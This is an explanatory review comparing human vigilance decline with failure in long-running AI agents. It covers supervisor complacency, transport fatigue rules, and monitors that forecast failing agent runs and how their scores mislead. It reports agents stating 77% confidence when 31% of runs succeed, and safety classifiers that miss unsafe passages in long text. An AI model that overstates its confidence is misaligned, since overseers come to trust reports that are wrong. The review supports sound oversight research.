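People differ widely in how much their performance declines, which average curves don't show. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) measured the change in d′ over 18 minutes. The average fall was 1.09 times the standard deviation of individual changes without feedback, and 0.40 times with regular feedback on performance. If individual changes followed a bell curve, about one person in seven would have shown no fall without feedback, and about one in three with it. Some of the spread is measurement noise, so the true shares could be smaller. Cognitive ability also affected how much people declined. Because d′ is calculated only from hits and false alarms, the experiment doesn't show whether feedback protected sensitivity or prevented lapses.

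Older adults generally have weaker attention and self-control than younger adults, but *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (Robison et al., 2022) found that they sustained their attention longer. Other differences between the groups only partly accounted for this. A supervisor's age, or a group average, is therefore a poor basis for deciding how long that supervisor can keep watch.

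### People and agents compared

The clearest similarity is that both people and agents do worse with exposure, but the pattern of decline differs. People's performance usually drops most in the first half-hour and then levels off. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about four times as many points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens as between 8,000 and 32,000. A manager who applied Mackworth's curve to that agent would expect its performance to level off just before the steepest drop.

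Memory load affects both people and models. Parasuraman's participants lost sensitivity when they had to compare a fast stream of sounds with a remembered standard, and Serval's model missed more repeated records when the first copy was far back in the run. A person's memory of the standard can fade or change, but the first copy of the record is still in the model's context, word for word, so the model is failing to use information it still has.

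A similar remedy may still work. Putting the standard next to every event turns a successive task into a simultaneous one. In Serval's experiment, starting each message with the correct record number corrected all 20 runs.

Human watchers and agents can also both recover after a reset. Mackworth's watchers still knew what to look for after their break, but clearing an agent's context removes its record of the work along with whatever was causing trouble. This is probably why so many of Xia and colleagues' search agents finished without an answer after a reset.

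Time alone does not affect a model. If an agent waits overnight for a reply and nothing enters its context, its next step starts from the same input as it would have the evening before. In people, an uneventful wait causes vigilance to decline, and lost sleep makes the decline worse. In one simulated radar task, detections fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 hours to 66. A limit on an agent's hours therefore makes sense only as a rough substitute for a limit on its steps or tokens, or as a limit on how long it goes without review.

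Researchers can also replay an agent's context as often as they like, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did to measure the harm from compaction. Psychologists cannot return a watcher to an earlier point in a task and rerun it, so they have to average over many watchers or many signals. This makes it hard to tell whether a watcher missed a particular signal by chance or because their mental state had worsened.

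Handing over to a fresh copy of the same model also differs from relieving a human watchkeeper, which helps because the replacement is rested. A fresh copy that receives the same record is in the same position as the old one. Menon and colleagues found that some models continued the drift of the agent they took over from. The handover helps only if it changes what the new copy reads, for example by leaving out a string of failed attempts.

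The evidence suggests that performance declines along only loosely similar curves in people and language models, and similar curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results in which jumping spiders' responses declined over time in much the same way as people's. Caffeine reduced the decline in spiders, as it does in people, which is some further evidence of a shared mechanism. No comparable evidence connects people with language models. Softmax dilution and position encoding have no known counterpart in a tired radar operator, and researchers have not shown that boredom or lost sleep affects a model's work.

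Human watchers and models may be most alike in how they respond to their own recent history. Watchers who have seen few signals become slower to report one, and models that read their own mistakes go on to make more. Adjusting to recent events can hurt performance in both cases, but the processes behind this similar behaviour could be entirely different.

Psychologists studying vigilance took about 15 years to begin separating sensitivity from criterion, and they still disagree about lapses. Most long-context tests report only accuracy, which doesn't separate the two. When an agent gives up more often late in a run, it may have become worse at finding the answer (lower sensitivity), or it may need more certainty before giving one (a stricter criterion). To tell these apart, researchers would have to include some questions with no answer and count false claims as well as missed answers.

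### The supervisor is also on watch

Automation turns people from operators into monitors. A user who approves every action still does part of the work, but one who lets an agent run and steps in when something looks wrong has a job much like that of Mackworth's subjects. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, so someone watching for them would be looking for events about as rare as the skips of Mackworth's clock.

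People are less likely to report a signal when signals are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of signals from 2% to 36% and found that both hits and false alarms rose as signals became more common. As agents become more reliable, their supervisors may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. An alarm can partly offset this by making failures more common among the runs a supervisor reviews. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs and 20 failures, the supervisor would review 178 flagged runs, 15 of them failures, so the share of failures would rise from 2% to about 8%.

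Supervisors also tend to trust a system that has been working well. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence. In a typical experiment, people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges and occasionally misses a fault. They catch far fewer of these faults when the system has been consistently reliable than when its reliability has varied. They do much better when watching the gauges is their only job. Complacency therefore appears mainly when people have other tasks to attend to, as someone supervising several agents while answering email would.

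The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. It also covers automation bias, where people follow wrong advice from a system or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A supervisor who relies on an alarm could make the second mistake if the alarm doesn't sound, missing a failure that would have been obvious to them without an alarm.

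Complacency and the vigilance decrement both lead to missed errors, but they develop differently. The decrement grows over a watch, and a break can reverse it. Complacency depends on trust and on what else the person is doing, so a rested supervisor with a good agent and a lot of other work could be complacent from the first minute. Duty limits and devices that monitor an operator's state mainly address tiredness.

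Most of this evidence comes from people monitoring lights, tones and gauges, whereas an agent's supervisor reads text and judges whether it makes sense. Studies of cognitive tasks have had very inconsistent results, and in one experiment detections rose over time when the rule for a signal was complicated. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley had people judge whether sets of four three-digit readings came from the higher of two ranges. Over time, lapses became more common, but people also judged the numbers more precisely, and the net change was small.

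That result is mildly encouraging for people who review agents' work. But in the experiment, one reading in five was a signal, readings came every 1.5 seconds, and the comparison was between four-minute blocks at the start and end. A supervisor may wait an hour for a single error, in a log that looks fine at a glance.

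## Fixed limits and fitted estimators in human work

Long before AI agents existed, regulators had to decide when tired people should stop working, and most set fixed limits on hours. Researchers have also built estimators, which infer a person's fatigue or workload from work schedules or from measurements of the eyes or brain. Transport has tried both, so its record is useful evidence on how to choose between them.

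### Limits on hours

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration limits truck drivers' hours. Its *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* allows up to 11 hours of driving after 10 consecutive hours off duty. Drivers can't drive beyond the 14th hour after coming on duty, and they must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. They must also stop driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8.

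The 11-hour limit counts only driving, while the 14-hour limit also counts time spent waiting to unload. A driver who comes on duty at 6:00 and naps for an hour at noon must still stop driving at 20:00, so the rule discourages the nap. FMCSA has been making the rules more flexible. Its *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) tied the 30-minute break to hours of driving instead of hours on duty. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials planned for 2027, one of which would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock. Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026) reports that in October the agency set out its plans for collecting data from the drivers.

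According to the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations*, the limits are meant to restrict time on task and leave time for sleep, but they can't ensure that drivers use that time to sleep. A driver who spends half of a ten-hour break looking after a sick child is still allowed 11 hours of driving in the next shift.

The exact limits are partly a matter of judgment. In 2010 FMCSA proposed a limit of either 10 or 11 hours of driving and said it favored 10, but the limit today is 11. Bus drivers may drive for only 10 hours but need only 8 hours off beforehand.

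It's hard to work out the right limit on driving hours from crash records. Many trucks have already stopped by the 11th hour, so researchers must compare the crashes in each hour with the amount of driving in that hour. The hours also fall at different times of day for different drivers. A driver who starts at 20:00 finishes the eighth hour at 04:00, when the body clock is near its lowest point. Extra crashes around then could come from the hours of driving, the hours awake or the time of night. Records of long agent runs pose a similar problem.

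Fixed limits still have advantages. An inspector can compare a logbook with the rules without knowing anything about sleep. Drivers don't have to admit to being tired, and employers can't argue that a particular driver is an exception. But an 11-hour limit applies equally to a rested driver at noon and an exhausted one at 4 a.m.

### A limit that varies

Airline rules show that a fixed limit can take some of these differences into account. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, part of the US federal regulations, limits a pilot's flight duty period, which runs from reporting for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The limit depends on the starting time and the number of flights. It applies to crews that have no extra pilots on board to relieve them. Part of the table, in hours, looks like this:

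| Start of duty | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Under the rules of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), a pilot with one flight may be on duty for up to 14 hours after starting at 8 a.m., but only 9 after starting at 3 a.m. The limit is 30 minutes shorter if the pilot hasn't adjusted to local time. Flying time has a separate limit of 8 or 9 hours, depending on when the pilot reports for work, according to the pilots' union ALPA.

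This is still a fixed threshold, because the airline can look up the limit before the duty begins. In effect, the table partly replaces an estimator, but it uses only a few inputs and leaves out how the pilot slept and how well that pilot copes with too little sleep.

### Fatigue estimates from work schedules

Biomathematical fatigue models go further by estimating how much sleep a person has had. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2008), in *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*, applied the SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness) model to American train crews. It was originally meant to predict fatigue in the US Army and Air Force.

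The software first estimates when each worker slept. It assumes a bedtime of 22:00 and up to eight hours of sleep, fits the sleep around shifts, commuting and calls to work, and generally rules out sleep between noon and 20:00. SAFTE then calculates an effectiveness score from 0 to 100 for every waking minute, as an estimate of alertness and reaction speed. The score falls as lost sleep builds up. It also follows the body clock, so it is much lower between midnight and 6:00 than in the afternoon.

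The table shows the scores for an average person who wakes at 7:00, after one day and after seven days of sleeping a given amount.

| Sleep per day | 16:00, after one day | 4:00, after one day | 16:00, after seven days | 4:00, after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 97 | 70 | 97 | 70 |
| 6 hours | 94 | 68 | 88 | 63 |
| 4 hours | 90 | 63 | 72 | 48 |

A score of 70 roughly corresponds to a blood alcohol level of 0.08. Suppose two truck drivers both sleep for eight hours and wake at 7:00. One comes on duty at 8:00 and the other at 20:00. Eight hours into their shifts, the first driver's score is 97 and the second's is 70, but the truck rules allow both the same driving time.

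Hursh and colleagues tested the model on accidents at five freight railroads. They collected the crews' work schedules for the 30 days before about 400 accidents due to human error and 1,000 due to faults in track or equipment. For each range of scores, they calculated

risk ratio = share of accidents in that range / share of working time in that range

If fatigue made no difference, the ratio would be about 1 in every range. For human-error accidents, the ratio rose as scores fell, with a correlation of −0.93 between score and risk. For track and equipment accidents, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance. This comparison makes it less likely that tired crews had more accidents only because they worked on more dangerous lines.

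The next table covers human-error accidents and excludes regular night workers. Each case is one crew member in an accident, and most accidents involved two crew members.

| Score | Share of working time | Share of cases | Risk compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or below | 58% | 65% | +11% |
| 80 or below | 35% | 40% | +14% |
| 70 or below | 19% | 23% | +21% |
| 60 or below | 7% | 10% | +39% |
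| 50 or below | 2.7% | 4.5% | +65% |

Hursh and colleagues found no score at which the risk jumped, so any cutoff involves weighing safety against cost. The correlation of −0.93 comes from just six averages, each covering thousands of hours of work, so it doesn't mean that the model can pick out the shifts that will end in an accident.

An alarm that sounded at scores of 70 or below would be on for 19% of working time and catch 23% of the cases. An alarm on at random for the same amount of time would catch 19%. The figures in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.54 for distinguishing the moment of an accident from ordinary working time, which is barely better than chance.

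Even if low scores caused all of the extra risk, making that work as safe as the rest would prevent only about 5% of the cases. It could still be worthwhile because those accidents are expensive. In *Analysis of the Relationship between Operator Effectiveness Measures and Economic Impacts*, Hursh, Fanzone and Raslear (2011) put their average cost at about $1.6 million, more than three times the overall average. But they valued each death at $6 million, so a few fatal accidents could have raised that average a lot.

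The 2011 report also gives a 62% increase in risk at scores of 70 or below, compared with 21% in the earlier study. The figure is higher partly because the report compares low-scoring work with all other work instead of with the average. That change alone would raise the earlier figure only to about 27%, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the use of average scores for whole crews.

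Hursh and colleagues say they did not set out to validate the model for individuals. They didn't measure how much the crews slept, and people vary widely in how much sleep they need. The scores also depend on assumptions that the user can change. For regular night workers, for example, the researchers let the software schedule sleep at times of day that it ruled out for everyone else.

Among those night workers, the link between scores and accidents wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 161 of them. Yet they may need a reliable estimate most, since they spent 70% of their working time at scores below 80, twice the share for other workers.

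Other models may do no better. Sherry and Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the Effectiveness of Fatigue Countermeasures in Rail Operations*, report that a comparison of fatigue models found little difference between them, and that none predicted the effects of restricted sleep, which is typical of railroad work, very well. *Procedures for Validation and Calibration* tested a second model, FAID, on 732 human-error accidents and 1,944 others. According to Sherry and Philbrick, its method included checking the new model against an already validated one. But two models that start from the same schedule can agree and both be wrong about how a particular person slept.

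### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera can monitor a driver directly for signs of drowsiness. One common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time, often over about a minute, that a driver's eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. A sleepy driver's slow eyelid closures raise this percentage, while ordinary blinks are too brief to add much. Other warning systems detect drifting within the lane or unusual steering.

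As with alarms for agents, false alarms are a bigger problem when the condition being detected is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of drowsy minutes but also sounds in 5% of alert minutes. In a laboratory test with sleep-deprived volunteers who are drowsy half the time, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. For a driver who is drowsy 1% of the time, only about 15% would be correct. Over 11 hours of driving, that driver would hear about 33 false alarms and 6 correct ones, and might well switch the system off.

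The designer could require two drowsy minutes in a row before the alarm sounds. That should reduce false alarms, but a truck at 60 miles an hour covers a mile during the extra minute. Drooping eyelids are also a late sign, since the driver is already impaired by the time they appear. A schedule-based model is less specific but can give a warning before the shift begins.

### Help that depends on workload

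An estimator can also decide when a person should get help instead of when to stop. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) to control how much of a set of tasks was automatic. The index that worked best was

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the strength of the signal in one frequency band. Fast beta waves tend to be stronger when people are alert, and the slower alpha and theta waves when they are relaxed or drowsy. The system gave the person more to do when engagement fell and took over some of the work when it rose.

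Pope and colleagues also ran the system in reverse, so that it amplified changes in engagement instead of counteracting them. They reasoned that a good index would make the system stable in its normal direction and unstable in reverse. The comparison showed that the index responded to the task, but not that the system helped people do the task better.

*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) tested whether it did. In the study, 36 people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered on a screen while counting high tones. For 12 of them, the system compared the last 20 seconds of the engagement index with the person's resting level. It took over the joystick task when the index was above that level and returned the task when the index was below.

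Another 12 people each got the same switches at the same times as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. The last 12 got a similar number of switches at random times. These two control groups were necessary because switching can help by itself. In an earlier experiment that Prinzel and colleagues describe, nine people did better when control switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60, though they also found the work more demanding.

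The people whose own brain activity controlled the switches made smaller errors and reported a lower workload than either control group. The paired group got the same amount of help, so the benefit depended on when the help came. But the groups were small, and the task was much simpler than flying an aircraft.

Wilson and Russell (2007) found a similar benefit in a more complex task, simulated drone control. A neural network estimated the operators' workload from brain activity and other bodily signals, and the system helped them when the estimate was high. The operators did better than with no help or with help at random times. The gain was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help for each operator instead of using a group average.

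### New days and new people

Prinzel and colleagues measured each person's resting level just before the experiment, but an estimator in everyday use would often have to rely on older data or on data from other people. *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task* notes that most earlier studies had trained and tested their classifiers on the same person, doing the same task at the same time. It found that an estimator trained on a memory task could also work well on a simulated job with several parts.

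The drop in accuracy can be large, though. In *Artificial Neural Network classification of operator workload*, classifiers for eight people averaged 86% accuracy when the test data came from the same session as the training data. In leave-one-out tests, which hold back some data from training, accuracy averaged 73% and ranged from 63% to 80% across people.

Studies that classify emotions from EEG have found even larger drops. In *Incorporation of Multiple-Days Information to Improve the Generalization of EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, a classifier trained and tested on the same day distinguished positive, neutral and negative emotions with more than 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 60% when training and testing took place on different days, although participants rated their emotions much the same each day. Workload may be easier or harder to recognize than emotion, but classifiers for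 both rely on the same kind of signal.

*Improving Cross-Day EEG-Based Emotion Classification Using Robust Principal Component Analysis* suggests why this happens. The EEG patterns for two emotions could shift so much between days that they almost swapped. A workload estimator with this fault would trigger help for people who had little to do and not for those who were overloaded. Training on more days did not solve the problem without correcting for the daily differences.

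The paper also warns that the way researchers test a classifier can hide the problem. Some studies average the results over every pairing of training and test days, including pairings where the classifier trains on later days than the one it has to predict, which would be impossible in real use.

A limit on hours doesn't need any of this testing, because an hour is the same length every day and for every driver.

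### A fixed limit with an estimator inside it

A fatigue risk management system can combine the two approaches. In its layered form, the legal limit on hours stays in place, and the employer uses fatigue models, staff reports and other data to find risky shifts within that limit. A railroad might move a 4:00 start or schedule a nap even though the original shift was legal. Hursh and colleagues suggest a similar role for SAFTE, as part of a plan to supplement existing regulations.

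The FAA's *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* has a section on fatigue risk management systems alongside its tables of limits. An airline with an approved system can get permission to exceed the standard limits if it shows that doing so is at least as safe. The system's fatigue estimates then help set the outer limit instead of being used only within it.

The layered form is useful because the limit and the estimator tend to fail in different situations. If the model's input is an assumed eight hours of sleep and the worker actually slept for three, the shift still ends at the limit. The model can flag a schedule that stays within the limit but has someone working at 4:00 after a week of short nights.

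But an employer can influence a model's output more easily than a clock reading. Changing the assumed bedtime or the cutoff score might make a risky schedule look acceptable. Someone other than the employer should therefore approve those settings, and the outer limit shouldn't depend on them.

The railroad studies support this scheme only indirectly. They show that accidents are more common when scores are low, but they don't show that changing the schedules prevents accidents. Hursh and colleagues say their results justify an experiment to test this. A railroad could run one by using the model to plan schedules at randomly chosen depots. Because serious accidents are rare, the railroad would probably also have to count lesser errors, such as passing a stop signal.

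### Possible lessons for agents

Agents don't sleep or have body clocks, so these results apply to them only by analogy. The airline table suggests that a fixed limit for agents need not be a single number. A company could set a lower step limit for tasks with irreversible actions, or for runs in which the software has already compacted the context several times. It would have to choose those limits from its own records, but it wouldn't have to estimate the risk of each run in progress.

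SAFTE's average curve is regular but barely helps identify individual failures. A curve of failure against context length could have the same weakness, so a company should check the within-task AUROC before using the curve to choose which runs to interrupt.

A new model version or a change in the agent's software may affect an estimator the way a new day affects an EEG classifier. An estimator fitted to the old version could become less accurate without any obvious sign, so the company should train it only on data from before recent runs and test it on those runs.

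Prinzel and colleagues' paired control group could also help test an alarm for agents. If the alarm triggers a restart at step 30 of one run, researchers could restart a second run of the same task at step 30, whatever its estimated risk, and repeat this for many pairs. If the runs restarted by their own alarms don't succeed more often than their partners, any benefit comes from the restarts themselves, and a fixed schedule of restarts would work just as well.

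## Signals that might forecast a failing run

To predict whether a run will fail while it is still in progress, software can ask the agent how confident it is, look at the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or measure activity inside the network. Several of these signals get high AUROC scores in published tests. But a signal can score well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, which doesn't help decide which attempt at a given task to interrupt.

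### Confidence during a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step of a search. They tested five open-weight models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model made eight runs per question, with up to 80 tool calls per run.

They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote. They used these probabilities to calculate perplexity, which is high when the written tokens had low probabilities, and entropy, which is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

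At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Perplexity was much less dependable, with a last-step AUROC of 0.85 for one pairing of model and question set but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for another.

Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

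Even these weak halfway scores may overstate how well a live monitor would predict failure, because the halfway point isn't known until a run ends. A 60-step run reaches it at step 30 and a 20-step run at step 10, but a live monitor would have to compare both runs at the same step.

The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through their runs, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but it would mislead anyone who read the confidence scores as probabilities of success.

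The wording of the confidence question might have weakened the early signal. In the main experiments, agents rated how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues checked this with one model by asking it for the probability that its current path would lead to the right answer. Its confidence still predicted the outcome poorly early in the run and well at the end.

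### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence was 70% and then 65%. Its confidence fell to 60% when it switched to searching for the Nobel laureate, and to 55% when it combined the two clues. The combined search led to the right person, and the agent's confidence rose to 85% and eventually 95%. An alarm set at 60% would have interrupted the run just before the agent found the answer.

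A program that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one change of approach in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, and an average of 8.5 per run. In the five steps before the last change, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

Question difficulty doesn't explain this change. When GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions are grouped by how many of the eight runs succeeded, the AUROC of confidence rises in every group between just before the last switch and five steps after it: from 0.49 to 0.74 in the hardest group, 0.54 to 0.82 in the middle group, and 0.57 to 0.77 in the easiest. But a live monitor couldn't use this rise, because it can't determine whether a switch will be the last.

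Path switching is probably only part of the explanation. Steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when the agent may have more evidence about its answer. Agents also switched less often on Humanity's Last Exam (in 36.9% of runs) than on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks (50.0%). If switching were the whole cause, early confidence should have been more informative on the exam. But for GLM-4.7, it was less informative on all three research sets, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62 before the end, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 on Terminal-Bench.

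Li and colleagues suggest that coding differs because commands change files, so early mistakes limit what the agent can do later. That may be true, but the Terminal-Bench figures pool 89 tasks of varying difficulty. An agent that was less confident on the harder tasks could get the same AUROC without recognizing which of its attempts were failing.

### Retrying after a run instead of intervening during it

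The researchers also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In the first, the agent stopped to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. In the second, it finished the run and started again if its final confidence was below 90%. Each new attempt began with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong, and the agent could make up to ten attempts.

Retrying after completion gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three question sets. One reason is that confidence halfway through a run barely distinguishes failing runs from successful ones. A 90% threshold at that point catches 96% of failures, but only 64% of the runs it flags fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At those average rates, the threshold would flag more than nine runs in ten. At the last step, the same threshold catches 76% of failures, and 88% of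 flagged runs fail.

Timing may not explain the whole difference. A restart also clears the context, while an agent that replans midway keeps all its failed searches in context. Xia and colleagues found that removing earlier context nearly eliminated inconclusive failures in search agents. The comparison also had no group that restarted at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right runs to repeat.

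Retrying works for research questions because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it. If an agent has already emailed a customer or deleted a file, low confidence at the last step comes too late to prevent the mistake.

A second model may detect trouble earlier than the agent's own confidence does. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 check GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. Hard questions produce more failed searches, so some of the halfway score may reflect question difficulty. Long transcripts can also make an automated reviewer less reliable, so developers need to test it at the transcript lengths they expect. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found that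 the share of unsafe passages caught by 15 safety classifiers fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the text grew from about 250 words to 32,000.

### The Fatigue Index

The Fatigue Index, which Marwah and colleagues introduced, uses measurements from inside the model. After each token, it combines three signs of trouble into a number from 0 to 1:

FI = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

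A is the share of the last layer's attention that goes to the prompt. E is zero while the entropy of the next-token prediction stays between 3.8 and 5.0, and rises toward 1 as the entropy moves outside that band. D is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt, as a fraction of a fixed maximum.

Suppose the prompt gets 5% of the attention, the entropy is 1.9, and the distance is half the maximum. An entropy of 1.9 is half the lower limit, so E is 0.5, and the index is 0.38 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.68. Marwah and colleagues turn an alarm on when a smoothed version of the index reaches 0.50 and turn it off when it drops to 0.40.

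One study reports an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting degraded output. But it tested text generation by models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, not agents, and no text was longer than 120 tokens. "Degraded" meant repetitive, and in the detailed test it meant the most repetitive quarter of texts.

The index also comes close to measuring repetition itself, because repetitive text has low entropy. In the detailed test, the full index had an AUROC of 0.98, entropy alone had 0.95, and attention alone had 0.31, which is worse than chance. Attention still has the largest weight in the index. The researchers justify that weight by arguing that attention to the prompt reflects whether the model is following instructions, which the repetition test doesn't measure.

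The index was much weaker as an early warning. It had a correlation with repetition of between 0.82 and 0.86 when calculated from the whole text, but only about 0.4 when calculated from the first 20 tokens.

Applying the index to an agent would raise further problems. In the same study, small models gave almost no attention to the prompt when they worked from 1,446 tokens. The exam agent starts with 6,000, so the attention term might stay near its maximum of 0.40 throughout both successful and failing runs. The index also isn't designed to detect the mistake that agent made, because a spreadsheet can list one exam too many without containing any repetition.

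### Probes on hidden states

A model's hidden state is the list of numbers the network computes for a token at a given layer. A probe is a simple classifier researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a run will fail.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results with agents in *Doomed from the Start*. They trained probes on three small models, with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game called TextCraft and a simulated shop called WebShop. After the first round in TextCraft, a probe on the largest model predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86. The signal came later in WebShop, where the AUROC for the smallest model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

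Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to stop runs early. They set a threshold for each of the first six rounds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. In the best case, this saved 60% of the tokens the agent would have generated. The probes also did better than a classifier that used only outward signs such as error messages. When the target was to let 95% of successful runs finish, the probe for the smallest model in WebShop saved 42% of tokens, while the classifier saved 10%.

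However good the underlying probe is, a developer needs at least 299 successful test runs to show, with 95% confidence, that an alarm goes off in at most 1% of successful runs. An alarm that went off in exactly 1% of them would still stay silent in all 299 test runs about 5% of the time, since 0.99^299 is about 0.05.

These AUROCs compare runs of different tasks. All runs of a task were on the same side of the train-test split, so a probe couldn't memorize which tasks were hard. But it could still learn what hard tasks tend to look like and recognize new ones. That is useful for saving tokens, but it doesn't show that the probe can recognize a failing attempt at a task the agent often completes.

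Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested whether a probe could forecast failure from the hidden states of a solution's first four tokens. On maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across all the problems. When Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, using 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the AUROC was 0.496, which is no better than chance.

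Using a separate classifier for each problem, Bulut found strong early signals of failure in attempts at three of the 22 problems, though failures were rare on all three. On two of them, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. This kind of failure may be detectable from the start, but most failures in the data came on harder problems, where the early signal was weak.

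Probes are also poor at showing where a solution went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems. A probe that read the whole solution detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. The researchers also tried to locate the step after which the model could almost never recover. No single probe did this better than a rule that used only the solution's length and guessed a late step.

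For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the failures in which one step ruined a recoverable solution, and 47% of those in which the solution stayed recoverable to the end. Someone using the probe to decide when to restart from an earlier step would therefore miss most of the cases where restarting would help.

### Splitting the AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show exactly how difficulty gets into the score. Some of the failure-success pairs that the AUROC compares come from the same task, and the rest come from different tasks. If w is the share of pairs from the same task, then

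pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

A task with P failed runs and N successful ones contributes P × N same-task pairs. The value of w is the sum of these pairs over all tasks, divided by the product of total failures and total successes.

In their example, one bug is fixed in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten, and the predictor scores each run only by its bug's failure rate. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs. Each bug contributes 9 same-task pairs, so w, the share of pairs that are same-task, is 0.18.

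The 18 same-task pairs are all ties, and each counts as half. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 pairs that match a failure on the hard bug with a success on the easy one, and misranks the one pair that matches a failure on the easy bug with a success on the hard one. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, but the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

With thousands of tasks, w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, is close to zero. The largest single-model collection in the study has about 1.1 billion pairs, of which only 38,576 come from the same task. If a monitor went from guessing on those pairs to ranking them all correctly, and its other comparisons stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.00002. When a study runs each task only once, w is exactly zero. As Bulut points out, the pooled score then can't show whether the monitor recognizes failing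 attempts at all.

Scoring each run only by how often the agent fails that task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.974 in this collection and 0.945 in another. Published AUROCs for failure predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. A predictor could reach those scores without using any information from the run itself, although this doesn't prove that the published predictors do so.

### Results within a task

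When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, most of the early signal disappeared. The runs were coding attempts by three Llama 3 models. The table shows the results for a predictor based on the agent's behavior so far, such as error messages, repetition and the tools it used.

| Turns seen | Runs still going | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
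| 2 | 79,929 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

More than half of the runs ended before turn 20, so the rows compare different sets of runs. To check whether this caused the improvement, the researchers followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.51 at the first turn to 0.60 at the tenth, so failing runs did become easier to recognize over at least the first ten turns.

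The features didn't predict which runs would fail in the larger single-model collection, which comes from a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, about the same as chance. Using the same features for both collections hardly changed the results, so the choice of features doesn't explain the difference between the collections.

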